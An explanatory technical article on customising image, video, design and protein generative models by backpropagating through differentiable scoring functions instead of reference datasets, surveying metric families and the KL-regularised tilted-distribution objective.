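# Customising Generative Models with Differentiable Metrics Instead of Reference Datasets, and When This Is Possible

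## From example images to scoring functions

A generative model is a neural network that has learned from a very large collection of images, texts, sounds or molecules to produce new ones of the same kind. It handles common things better than particular ones. For example, an image model can draw a dog but not the user's own dog, and a protein model can generate plausible sequences without accounting for whether a given protein is stable enough to be useful. Customisation means changing such a pretrained model (the base model), or a single run of it, so that its outputs show a chosen concept. Usually someone collects a few examples of the concept, called a reference set, and trains the model on them. Another method, which need not involve examples, is to write or borrow a function that scores any output, called a metric, and adjust the model to raise the score. Papers more often call the metric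 a reward, or a loss if lower is better.

### Making an image out of noise

Most work on customising image generators concerns diffusion models and their close relatives, flow models. The standard recipe for diffusion comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a clean image x_0 and mix it with random noise ε:

x_t = α_t · x_0 + σ_t · ε

Here t runs from 0, the clean image, to T, which is almost pure noise. As t increases, α_t shrinks and σ_t grows. In the schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, with 1,000 levels of noise, the last mixture keeps about 0.6% of the original image's strength. A network receives the mixture and t, and predicts ε. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted noise and the true noise, which is known because it was added during training.

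To make a new image, a procedure called the sampler starts from noise x_T with no image underneath and applies the network anyway. The predicted noise, call it ε̂, also yields a guess at the finished picture, by simple rearrangement of the mixing formula:

x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t · ε̂) / α_t

This is the one-step estimate (many papers call it the Tweedie estimate). Early in sampling it is a poor guess, because a great many clean images could lie behind the same noise and the network's best answer is roughly their average, which is a blur. So the sampler does not stop there. It mixes the guess with slightly less noise than before,

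x_next = α_next · x̂_0 + σ_next · ε̂

and applies the network again to this new noisy state, as one may call any unfinished output along the way. After some dozens of rounds the noise is gone. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the process as a refinement from coarse structure to fine detail. The version above is deterministic, so the same starting noise always leads to the same image. The original sampler of Ho and colleagues adds a little fresh noise at each step.

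Flow models use a straight-line mixture, x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_T with t between 0 and 1, and their network predicts the velocity x_T − x_0 instead of the noise. The sampler follows that velocity backwards from noise to image in small steps, and the one-step estimate is x_t minus t times the predicted velocity. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) lists images, video, speech, proteins and robotics among the uses of these models. Closed-form transformations can turn diffusion outputs into flow velocities (*Cross-Space Distillation*, 2026), so most methods for customising one kind of model also work for the other.

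A text-to-image model also takes a prompt, which a text encoder turns into a set of numbers c, called the conditioning. The network uses c at every step. Many models, including the widely used open model Stable Diffusion, denoise a compressed code instead of pixels, and a decoder then turns the finished code into a picture.

### Gradients and backpropagation

The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each input. Each slope is how fast the result changes when that input alone rises a little. For f(a, b) = a² + 3b at the point a = 2, b = 1, the gradient is (4, 3). A small step along the gradient raises the result, and a small step against it lowers it. Training a neural network consists of many small steps against the gradient of a loss, with the network's weights as the inputs.

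A network has millions or billions of weights, and testing them one by one would take too long. But the network is a long chain of simple operations, each with a known slope, and by the chain rule of calculus, slopes along a chain multiply. Backpropagation does this multiplication from the result back towards the inputs, and one backward sweep gives the slope for every weight. The sweep needs the intermediate values from the forward run, which must be kept in memory. Modern software handles all of this automatically. Lipman and colleagues give a complete program of under sixty lines that trains a small flow model on points in the plane; one line runs the backward sweep and the next updates the weights.

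Ordinary training of a diffusion or flow model doesn't run the sampler. The trainer already has x_0, so the mixing formula gives a noisy state at any level t directly, and checking the network's prediction there takes one call to the network per example at each training step. Training earlier flow models meant simulating the whole path from noise to data and differentiating through the simulation. Lipman and colleagues give the resulting computational burden as the reason researchers looked for something better. A metric brings this problem back, because it scores finished outputs and there is no x_0 until the sampler has made one.

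### Teaching a concept with examples

The two best-known methods of customisation from examples keep the ordinary training loss and change only what goes into it.

Textual Inversion, which Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) introduced in *An Image is Worth One Word*, learns a new word for an object from three to five pictures of it. A text encoder first splits a prompt into tokens and looks up a vector for each one in a table of word embeddings. Gal and colleagues add an entry for a made-up word, S*, and start it at the vector of a rough description such as "cat" or "sculpture". They then train only this vector for 5,000 gradient steps, keeping the model's 1.4 billion parameters fixed, so that prompts like "A photo of S*" help the model remove noise from the pictures. Afterwards, S* can be used in any prompt, such as one for an oil painting of S* on a wall.

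*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2023) changes the network instead. It pairs three to five photographs of, say, one dog with the prompt "a [V] dog", where [V] is a token so rare that the model associates almost nothing with it, and fine-tunes all the layers on these pairs. If the model trains only on these photographs, the plain word "dog" starts to produce that particular dog, and the dog tends to appear only in the poses photographed. To counter both problems, *DreamBooth* generates about 1,000 images of ordinary dogs with the original model and adds a second loss term for training on those as well. About 1,000 iterations are enough, which takes about five minutes on one NVIDIA A100 processor. When Ruiz and colleagues asked people which method kept the subject more faithfully, 68% of answers favoured DreamBooth, 22% favoured Textual Inversion and the rest were undecided.

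Fine-tuning every layer leaves the user with a full-size copy of the model for each concept. The common way to avoid this is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced for language models. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W_0 and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W_0 + BA. If W_0 is square and 12,288 numbers wide, as in GPT-3, it holds about 151 million weights. With an inner width (the rank) of 4, B and A together hold about 98,000. B starts at zero, so before training the customised model is identical to the base model. On GPT-3, LoRA reduced the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA works with a gradient from any source, so it is used to customise models both by examples and by metrics.

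### Replacing the examples with a function

Pan, Liew and colleagues (2023), in *AdjointDPM*, state the alternative in one line:

minimise L(Φ(x_T, c, θ)) over x_T, c or θ

Φ is the entire sampler, from starting noise to finished output, and θ is the network's weights. The formula doesn't include a training set. L can be any differentiable function of the output, meaning that a computer can calculate its gradient with respect to that output. When the goal is to increase a metric r, L is −r.

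The result depends on which variable is adjusted. Adjusting the starting noise x_T improves one image without changing the model. Adjusting the conditioning c can produce a reusable piece of prompt, similar to the word S* in Textual Inversion. Adjusting the weights θ changes everything the model generates afterwards. Pan and colleagues worked at all three levels. They used a dog-breed classifier to steer the noisy states of individual images, learned an embedding that adds background blur, and tuned weights towards a painting style.

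When optimising a model's weights, one good image is not enough, so the objective must be an average. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, maximise the expected value of r over many prompts and many draws of starting noise. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contrasts fine-tuning on a reward with standard fine-tuning, which applies the pretraining loss to new data instead of replacing it.

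Pan and colleagues give two reasons for customising a model with a metric instead of example images. First, most methods that learn from examples assume at least three to five of them and generalise worse with fewer, but sometimes only one exists, such as a single photograph retouched by a professional or a painting in a style the artist used only once. Second, some requirements are too abstract for any practical set of examples to represent. If the concept is "brighter", for example, five bright photographs will also share many other features, perhaps a beach setting or the same camera, and the training loss can't distinguish the intended feature from the rest. Gal and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing pictures with varied backgrounds and poses, which requires having enough pictures to choose from.

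Biology and chemistry give a stronger reason to use scoring functions. Uehara and colleagues list goals such as how stable a protein is, how efficiently a cell translates an RNA sequence, and how well a molecule docks with its target. A diffusion model of molecules reproduces the range of its training data, but chemists usually want molecules at the far end of that range or beyond it. No one can collect examples of molecules better than all known ones, but a scoring function can at least rank such candidates if it is still accurate for them.

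Some concepts are easier to show in an example image than to specify. Gal and colleagues asked people to describe objects in up to thirty words, well enough for an artist to recreate them, and found that the captions missed finer features such as the colour pattern on a teapot. One mug in the shape of a skull was hard to describe at all. Writing a function that picks out only that mug would presumably be harder still, unless the function included a photograph of it. A metric can use an example in this way. Pan and colleagues, for instance, produce a painting style with a function that compares each output with one reference picture.

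### One turn of the loop

Average brightness is a very simple metric. An image is a list of N numbers between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), and the metric r is their mean. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has N = 786,432 numbers. The goal is to tune the model's weights so that its pictures come out brighter.

Each round of training has four steps. The first is to draw starting noise, choose a prompt such as "a photo of a house", and run the sampler to the end. The second is to score the image by adding up its pixel values and dividing by N, which might give 0.42. The third is to calculate how the score changes with each of the model's weights. The slope of the mean with respect to each pixel value is always 1/N, so it needs no computation. The computation goes into carrying that slope back through the decoder and the sampling steps to the weights. Clark and colleagues sample in 50 steps, and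 a full backward pass has to cross all of them, which takes a lot of memory. The result is a number for each weight that shows how much brighter this house would be if that weight were slightly larger. The fourth step is to move every weight a little in the direction that raises the score. The next round uses new noise and a new prompt.

If the trainable weights are a LoRA, the user can also adjust the strength of the customisation after training. Clark and colleagues show that scaling down the LoRA weights gives models between the base model and the customised one, which for this metric should mean something like a half-brightened house. Tuning the starting noise or the prompt embedding instead changes only the fourth step, which then updates the noise or the embedding rather than the weights.

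The third step is also where a metric can fail to qualify. If r returned only 1 for "bright" and 0 for "dark", it would still score every image, but its slope would be zero almost everywhere, so the update would change nothing.

A gradient that is the same number for every pixel can still teach a model something when it is applied to the weights, because it then has to act through whatever the network can already draw. At first that probably means more daylight, snow or pale walls. Applied directly to the pixels, the same gradient would only fade the picture towards white. The method's predecessors had no generator and did adjust the pixels directly. Neural style transfer, which Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2015, adjusts an image until its statistics in a vision network match those of a painting. Other researchers adjusted images to raise a classifier's score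 for one chosen class. Later, as Gal and colleagues recount, several projects searched inside a pretrained generator instead and scored its images with CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture fits a text.

Even with a generator in the loop, r is highest for a blank white image, because it measures only average brightness and not whether the image shows a house. Anyone running this loop therefore has to stop it early or add a penalty for moving away from the base model.

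## Kinds of metric that can define a concept

A metric for average brightness takes one line to write and uses no training data, but few concepts can be defined this simply. Nobody has a short formula for "painted in watercolour" or "no people in the background", so the usual way to get such a metric is to use a network that someone else trained to recognise the concept. The user then needs no example images, but the network was trained on a great many, and the metric reflects whatever those images had in common.

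A borrowed network's gradient is computed by backpropagation, as in training, but the network's own weights stay fixed, or "frozen". Backpropagation continues to the network's input, which gives the metric's derivative with respect to each pixel. These derivatives are then passed back into the generator.

### Direct formulas

The plainest metrics need no network. Clark and colleagues, for example, taught Stable Diffusion to make simple pictures by favouring those that survive JPEG compression. JPEG splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the strength of each pattern, the fine ones most heavily. If c compresses a picture and d decompresses it, the metric is

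r(x) = −‖x − d(c(x))‖²

The right-hand side is the squared difference between the original and restored pictures, summed over all pixels and negated. A clear sky is nearly unchanged after restoration and scores close to the maximum of 0, while gravel loses much of its detail and scores far lower.

The size of the compressed file, a more obvious measure of simplicity, is a whole number of bytes, so it has no useful slope, like the 1-or-0 brightness score. The rounding inside JPEG causes the same problem, and the common JPEG libraries supply no gradients. Clark and colleagues therefore rewrote compression and decompression in JAX, a Python library that differentiates programs automatically, and fixed the compression ratio at 4. The fine-tuned model placed smooth subjects on plain, single-colour backgrounds. When they reversed the sign of r, it filled both subject and background with intricate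 texture, and after too much training it drew an octopus with more than eight arms.

This metric uses no training data, though JPEG's designers built in assumptions about which details people fail to notice. It can distinguish plain images from busy ones, but little else.

### Distances between network features

A network that recognises objects turns a picture into layers of features. Each feature channel responds to some pattern, such as a diagonal edge or a patch of fur, and records how strongly the pattern appears at each position. Write one layer as a matrix F, with a row for each channel and a column for each position. The Gram matrix is then

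G = FFᵀ

Its entry G_ij multiplies the strength of channel i by the strength of channel j at every position and adds up the products. Suppose that one channel responds to blue and another to swirls, and a picture has three positions. If both channels read (1, 1, 0), their entry is 2. If the swirls are somewhere else and read (0, 0, 1), it is 0. Shuffling the positions of both channels together changes nothing. So G records which patterns occur together and forgets where they occur, which is a fair first approximation to what people mean by a painter's style. The loss is the squared difference between the Gram matrix of the output and that of a reference picture, usually summed over several layers:

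L(x) = Σ ‖G(x) − G(x_ref)‖²

Pan and colleagues used this to define a painting style from one image. The metric depends on that image and on the recognition network's training data. In the original style-transfer work, Gatys and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

If the positions matter, one can compare the features directly, without the Gram step. LPIPS, a widely used measure of this kind, scores how similar two pictures look. *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (Kumari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added it as a loss between a photograph and its edited version, to stop the edit from altering the rest of the scene. This helped somewhat but often interfered with the edit, because a metric that rewards similarity works against any instruction to change something.

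### Similarity between an image and a text

A feature distance needs a picture to measure from. CLIP removes that need. It consists of an image encoder E_I and a text encoder E_T, trained together on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts so that a picture and its caption land at nearby points in one shared space. The plain CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two points:

r(x) = cos(E_I(x), E_T(text))

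With CLIP, any sentence defines a metric, and the gradient is backpropagated through the image encoder. A year before Textual Inversion, *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) used CLIP to adapt a whole generator to a new kind of picture without showing it any examples. The generator was StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that makes a picture in one pass from a random code w.

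They reject the plain score as the training loss for two reasons. First, the generator can raise the score with tiny pixel changes that push E_I(x) towards the text without making the picture look more like what the text describes. Second, the score does not reward variety. If one picture of a cat lies closest to the word "cat", the best solution may be a generator that produces that picture for every code.

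Their replacement measures a change instead of a position. They keep a frozen copy of the original generator beside the one in training, give both the same code w, and ask for two texts, one for the old domain and one for the new:

ΔT = E_T(new text) − E_T(old text)
ΔI = E_I(G_train(w)) − E_I(G_frozen(w))
L = 1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)

The loss is zero when the picture has moved in the direction that leads from "dog" to "cat". A two-dimensional toy version of CLIP's space shows how this discourages a generator from making only one picture. Two of the original dogs are at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the text direction is (0, 1). If the new generator turns both dogs into the same cat at (0, 1), the first has moved by (0, 1) and its loss is 0, but the second has moved by (−1, 1), at 45 degrees to the text direction, so its loss is about 0.29. If the second dog becomes a different cat at (1, 1), both losses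 are 0. Gal and colleagues argue that the tiny pixel changes are also harder to find, because they now have to fool CLIP in the right direction from an endless supply of different starting pictures.

The method converted photographs to sketches, faces to werewolves and dogs to a range of other animals, typically within a few minutes of training. Some targets, such as dogs that resemble the actor Nicolas Cage, have no real examples. Texture changed more easily than shape. Large changes of shape needed longer training, which destabilised the network, so at each iteration Gal and colleagues trained only the layers most relevant to the change. Even then, the dog-to-cat generator still produced dogs, cats and animals in between until they trained an extra network to steer its codes towards the cats.

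A target image can replace the new text in *StyleGAN-NADA*'s loss. *A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (2023) explains that ΔT then becomes the direction from the average of the original generator's pictures to that image. A text-to-image diffusion model can also replace CLIP as the critic. *StyleGAN-Fusion* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2024) used one to adapt GANs to text prompts without pictures of the target.

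### Classifiers and detectors

CLIP covers nearly any concept loosely. A classifier covers a fixed list of them and gives each a probability, so the natural metric is

r(x) = log p(y | x)

for the wanted class y. The breed classifier with which Pan and colleagues steered individual images belongs here. The data inside are the labelled pictures, and they can define a class in an unexpected way. Clark and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a mouse while training it to satisfy the class "cat" in ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet. The animals mostly kept their mouse shape and acquired cat-like textures. For that classifier, apparently, a cat is largely a matter of fur.

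Detectors also locate what they recognise. OWL-ViT, the detector that Clark and colleagues used, accepts any text as a query and returns boxes around the matching objects, each with a score. For a set of queries Q, they added up the scores:

r(x) = ± Σ_{q in Q} Σ_{boxes b} score(b, q, x)

Fine-tuning with the minus sign removes the queried objects from the images. For a farmers' market prompt with the queries "a person" and "people", most of the base model's images had people in the background, but after fine-tuning, all of them contained only vegetables. The plus sign was used with the prompt "a bowl of fruit" and the query "strawberry", and the bowls filled with more and more strawberries as training went on. The formula sets no target number. Using the areas of the boxes instead of their scores also worked.

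Summing the scores gives a usable gradient because they change smoothly as a figure fades or blurs, whereas a count of detected people would change in jumps.

### Models of human preference

Some concepts have no name in a detector's vocabulary. "Attractive" is one, and "a good picture for this prompt" is another. For these, researchers collect human judgements and fit a network to them. The judgements are usually choices between two images a and b for the same prompt c, and a common way to turn choices into a score is to assume that

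p(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a, c) − r(b, c))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If a scores one point more than b, people should choose it 73% of the time. Training raises the probability of the choices that people actually made, and r is then a metric like any other.

The best-known models differ mainly in whom they asked and about what:

- The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network on top of CLIP's image encoder that predicts a rating from 1 to 10. LAION, the non-profit organisation behind it, trained its second version on about 440,000 rated images. It ignores the prompt.
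- ImageReward (2023) learned from about 137,000 comparisons by expert annotators.
- PickScore (2023) learned from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of more than 500,000 examples from a web app whose users generated pairs of images from their own prompts and chose between them.
- Human Preference Score v2, or HPSv2 (2023), learned from 798,090 choices over 433,760 pairs of images. Its makers drew the prompts from a gallery of user prompts and a set of photo captions, generated images with many different models, and hired annotators to choose.

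PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned versions of the same large CLIP-type network, so their gradients come from the same kind of network as CLIP's, but they define different concepts. Clark and colleagues trained separate models on the LAION predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 with the same 45 animal prompts, and got visibly different pictures. HPSv2 generally made the pictures more colourful and less photorealistic. They also trained one model on all three at once, with weights of 10 for PickScore, 2 for HPSv2 and 0.05 for the LAION predictor. They chose these weights by trying a few settings and looking at the samples, and the weights differ so widely because the three gradients differ in size. The combined model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the base model did so less than half the time.

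*DiT-Reward* (2026) builds a preference model on the image generator instead of on CLIP. The argument is that a network that can compose a picture from a prompt must already represent composition, quality and fit to the prompt. The generator is designed for noisy input, so the method adds noise to the image before scoring it, but only a little, because more would noticeably change the picture.

All of these models average over many people's judgements. Someone whose taste differs from the average would have to collect new judgements, which are another kind of reference set.

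### Questions to a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images. Given a picture and a question, it produces a number, called a logit, for each possible next word, and a larger logit means a more probable word. Kumari and colleagues turn a yes-or-no question into a metric by comparing just two of them:

r(x) = log σ(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no)

The metric log σ(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no) is the log-probability of "yes" when "no" is the only alternative. The logits vary continuously, unlike the printed answer. The metric's slope with respect to ℓ_yes − ℓ_no is 1 minus the probability of "yes", so the training signal is strongest for pictures that fail. The slope is 0.98 when the model gives "yes" a 2% chance and 0.02 when it gives "yes" a 98% chance. *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) uses a more general form that sums the log-probabilities of all the words in the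 desired answer.

The question put to the VLM can refer to something drawn on the image. *Dual-Process Image Generation* pastes a strip of colours along the bottom of each generated image and asks whether the colours match, or draws a red line and asks whether the horizon lies on it. Other overlays set the thickness of lines in a cartoon, or mark two points and specify which should be nearer to the camera. The method needs no reference images because the VLM judges the generator's own images. Training a LoRA for each new control takes up to 100 iterations, which is at most three minutes on one 80 GB A100 GPU.

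Questions can also express facts about the world. A pen in a glass of water should look bent, but many image models draw it straight. On CommonsenseT2I, a benchmark of 150 pairs of such cases, the image model Flux Schnell was right 24% of the time. Training on VLM questions raised this to 45%. Having GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write more explicit prompts instead raised it to 51%, and doing both raised it to 62%. GPT-4o also wrote the training questions and judged the final images, so part of the gain may reflect agreement with GPT-4o's judgments rather than more accurate images.

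The quality of such a metric depends on the model behind it. Kumari and colleagues trained an image editor by asking a VLM whether each edit had happened and whether the rest of the picture had stayed the same. The editor scored 4.59 out of 10 on a benchmark of editing requests with a 0.5-billion-parameter VLM, and 6.10 with a 7-billion-parameter VLM from the same family. Without the question about the rest of the picture, the score was 5.76. Without another loss that kept the outputs close to what the original generator would produce, the pictures were unrealistic and the score was 1.93. The training used no edited pictures, but it did use about 3 million unedited ones, and the score fell to 4.66 with 1% of them.

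Because one question about a whole video covers too much, *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) breaks each prompt into separate questions about its objects and actions, the physics of the motion and the visual quality. A VLM writes the reference answers in advance, each a "yes" followed by an explanation, and the metric is the average log-probability of all the words in them. This raised the video model Wan2.1's score on the VBench-2.0 benchmark by 2.39 points to 55.38, which is 1.83 points above the best competing method. Nobody had to collect preferences or train a reward model, so the paper calls the metric free. The method did need 5,077 captioned clips, because for the questions about physics and quality the VLM compares the generated video with a real one that has the same caption.

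A VLM can also score an image without being asked a question. *PromptEcho* (2026) shows the image to a frozen VLM and measures how well the VLM predicts the words of the prompt, averaged over the words. It uses this score for reinforcement learning without taking the score's gradient, though the formula is differentiable.

### Simulators and design measures

Engineers usually know what they want as a list of numbers: a bicycle frame below a certain weight that bends less than so much under load. Regenwetter and Ahmed (2022), in *Design Target Achievement Index*, turn such a list into one score. For each goal, let u be the performance divided by its target, so that u = 1 just meets the target. Each goal then contributes

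s(u) = α(u − 1) if u ≤ 1
s(u) = (α/β)(1 − e^(β(1 − u))) if u > 1

(The first line printed in the paper has the opposite sign, apparently by mistake, since the minimum of −α per goal that Regenwetter and Ahmed derive requires u − 1.) The weight α sets how important the goal is, and β sets how quickly the benefit of exceeding the target shrinks. With α = 1 and β = 4, a frame at half its target scores −0.5, where the slope is 1, and a frame 50% above its target scores about 0.22, where the slope is 0.14. The gradient therefore comes mainly from the goals that the design still misses. The index adds up the contributions and rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1.

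A simpler measure would be the share of targets met, but this share changes in jumps, so it gives no useful gradient. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* (2023), a survey of metrics for generated designs, describes both the share and the index, and presents the index as more flexible for nuanced goals.

The index has a gradient, but the performance figures come from a simulation of stresses in the frame that is too slow to run inside the training loop. Regenwetter and Ahmed therefore trained a small neural network, called a surrogate, to approximate the simulator, using a dataset of 4,500 bicycle frames with 37 design variables and 10 performance goals. The surrogate accounted for about 68% of the variation in the simulated results. A more accurate surrogate already existed, but it relied partly on decision trees, which have no gradient.

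They set each target at a level that only a quarter of the existing frames reached. Their full method, a GAN trained with the index and with a classifier that recognises impossible frames, met 69.8% of the targets in the real simulator, against 48.4% for an earlier version with neither. Most of the gain seems to have come from the classifier. The generator met 67.7% of the targets with the classifier alone and 51.4% with the index alone.

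Protein designers can use structure predictors in the same way. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind trained on roughly 170,000 known protein structures, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence and gives a confidence score for each position. Because AlphaFold 2 is a neural network, these scores have a gradient with respect to the sequence, provided each position is represented by probabilities over the twenty amino acids instead of a single letter. In BindCraft, Pacesa and colleagues follow that gradient to design proteins that bind to a chosen target. They adjust the sequence directly, without a generator, much as the early image methods adjusted pixels. Such a predictor substitutes for a laboratory test, but its guidance becomes less reliable as the sequences become less like the proteins it was trained on.

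### Metrics on a whole set of outputs

All the metrics so far score one output at a time, so they can't define concepts that describe a collection of outputs. For example, someone might want pictures whose brightness varies as it does in their photo album, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. This standard deviation is a property of the whole set, and scoring each picture by its distance from 0.5 would give them all the same brightness.

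The Fréchet distance compares two collections. For a single feature such as brightness, it is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For many features at once, with means μ and covariance matrices Σ (which record how each feature varies and how each pair varies together), it becomes

FD = ‖μ_ref − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_ref + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_ref Σ_gen)^½)

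where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The features come from a frozen network. With the recognition network Inception this is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which researchers have used for years to grade image generators. Every term has a gradient, so it could always have served as a loss. The obstacle was the number of images. Inception gives 2,048 features, and their covariance matrix holds about 2.1 million distinct numbers, which a batch of a thousand images can't pin down. A reliable estimate takes something like 50,000 images, and nobody can run a backward sweep through that many at each training step.

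Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, separate the two numbers. Their method keeps a queue of features from recently generated images, computes the distance over the whole queue, and sends gradients only through the newest batch of 1,024. The older features count as constants. Without the queue, training made a generator worse and its FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84 (lower is better). With a queue of 50,000 it fell to 0.89. A queue of 500,000 did less well, at 1.22, because the oldest features came from a generator that had since changed. A running average does the job with less memory:

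μ_new = β·μ_old + (1 − β)·μ_batch

and likewise for the second moments, from which the covariance follows. With β = 0.999 the FID reached 0.81. Although this was the lowest FID among the versions that they compared, it didn't go with the best-looking pictures. Training on the features of newer networks gave better-formed objects and a worse FID. *AdvFD* (2026) responds to the blind spots of fixed networks by adding one that keeps adapting as the generator changes.

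*Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) applies the queue to generators of medical images. It generates 32 extra images at each iteration to refresh the queue faster and improve the estimate of the distance. It doesn't track gradients for these images, so they use little memory and don't contribute directly to the update.

This metric comes closest to an ordinary reference set because it summarises one. Training uses only the means and covariances of the reference images, computed once in advance. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against the statistics of 60,000 stylised pictures made with GPT-4o, and it took on their look while keeping the content of prompts recognisable. A user with five photographs couldn't do the same, because five photographs, like five generated images, are too few to determine a covariance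 matrix.

Text can supply the target statistics instead. *Improving Diversity in Zero-Shot GAN Adaptation with Semantic Variations* (Jeon, 2023) extends the *StyleGAN-NADA* loss by creating variations on the target text, which give a range of text directions. It then matches the mean and spread of the image directions to those of the text directions. This restores some of the variety that a single fixed direction would remove, and it needs no target images.

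Often a user cares about one attribute rather than 2,048 features. Say that half the pictures of "a doctor" should show women. A classifier gives each image x a probability p_k(x) for each value k of the attribute, and the average over a batch, p̄_k, estimates the generator's current mix. If q_k is the wanted share, one possible loss is

L = Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p̄_k)

which is zero when the two mixes agree. Applied to single images, this loss would favour faces that the classifier can't decide about. Even in a batch, the average could reach one half through eight ambiguous faces, so the loss needs a second term that favours clear cases. Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, avoid the problem by assigning a definite target value to each image in the batch, so that the assignments add up to the wanted mix and change as few images as possible.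 Small batches cause trouble here too. A generator that already produces women exactly half the time will give four in a batch of eight only 27% of the time, and in the other batches the loss will push it away from a mix that was right.

### The families compared

In the table, the minus signs turn losses into metrics to be raised.

| Family | Typical metric | Source of the gradient | A concept it has defined | Data inside |
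|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct formula | −‖x − d(c(x))‖² | The formula, rewritten so that every step has a slope | Simple or intricate pictures | None |
| Feature distance | −‖G(x) − G(x_ref)‖² | Recognition network | The style of one painting | Over a million labelled photographs and one reference picture |
| Text–image similarity | cos(ΔI, ΔT) | CLIP's image encoder | Sketches instead of photographs | 400 million captioned images |
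| Classifier or detector | Log-probability of a class, or sum of detection scores | Classifier or detector | A market without people | Labelled images |
| Human preference | Score fitted to people's choices or ratings | Usually a fine-tuned CLIP-type network | Pictures that raters like | About 137,000 to 800,000 judgements |
| Question to a VLM | log σ(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no) | VLM | Colour palette, height of the horizon | The VLM's training data, sometimes reference clips |
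| Simulator or design measure | Sum of s(u) over the goals | Surrogate network | Bicycle frames that meet ten targets | 4,500 simulated frames |
| Set of outputs | −FD | Frozen encoder, through the newest batch only | The look of a picture collection | Means and covariances of 60,000 images, plus the encoder's training data |

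## What distribution the metric asks for

A metric ranks outputs but doesn't determine how often a customised model should produce each one. Someone who uses average brightness as the metric might want the brightest pictures the model can draw, or its usual range of pictures with the brighter ones appearing more often. The formulas for these two goals differ by one term.

Write p_base(x) for the probability that the base model produces output x, and p_new(x) for the same probability after customisation. The simpler goal is the highest average score:

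maximise E_new[r(x)]

where E_new is the average over the customised model's outputs. Clark and colleagues train towards this objective. The base model supplies the starting weights and then drops out of the problem, so the ideal solution puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, or shares it among several if they tie. As Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, point out, maximising the score alone leaves open which properties of the base model to preserve.

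The other goal puts a price on departing from the base model:

maximise E_new[r(x)] − β · KL(p_new ‖ p_base)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p_new(x)/p_base(x)) over the customised model's outputs. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the customised model often produces outputs that the base model rarely produces. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Tuning language models on human preferences usually aims at this second goal. According to *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024), most methods for diffusion models had largely ignored the base distribution.

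### The tilted distribution

The penalised problem has an exact solution, which Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, write as

p*(x) = p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the base model's outputs. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the result is called the tilted distribution.

The proof is short. Take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the score:

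r(x) = β ln(p*(x)/p_base(x)) + β ln Z

Now put this expression into the objective. The terms with p_base cancel, which leaves

E_new[r(x)] − β · KL(p_new ‖ p_base) = β ln Z − β · KL(p_new ‖ p*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the customised model. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when p_new equals p*. So the tilted distribution p* is the only best solution, and the objective's value there is β ln Z. This holds only if Z is finite, as it is for any metric with an upper limit. Z is infinite if the score grows faster than the base model's probability shrinks, as with r(x) = x², β = 1 and a standard normal base.

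*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* reaches the same formula by setting a derivative to zero. At the optimum, r(x) − β ln(p*(x)/p_base(x)) is the same for every output x, so shifting a little probability from one output to another does not improve the objective.

*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) describes tilting as reweighting the base model's outputs. If the metric is average brightness and β = 0.1, tilting multiplies the probability of a picture scoring 0.62, relative to one scoring 0.42, by e², or about 7.4. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the distribution, because the normalising constant Z cancels it. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without knowing the metric's units.

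When r(x) is a classifier's log-probability, log p(y | x), the tilt at β = 1 is p_base(x) · p(y | x) / Z, because the exponential undoes the logarithm. By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of the base model's outputs given class y. A smaller β favours outputs that the classifier assigns to the class with more confidence.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that an output is a single number, that the base model draws it from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and that the metric is r(x) = −(x − 3)²/2, which is highest at 3. With β = 0.5,

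p*(x) ∝ exp(−x²/2) · exp(−(x − 3)²) ∝ exp(−(3/2)(x − 2)²)

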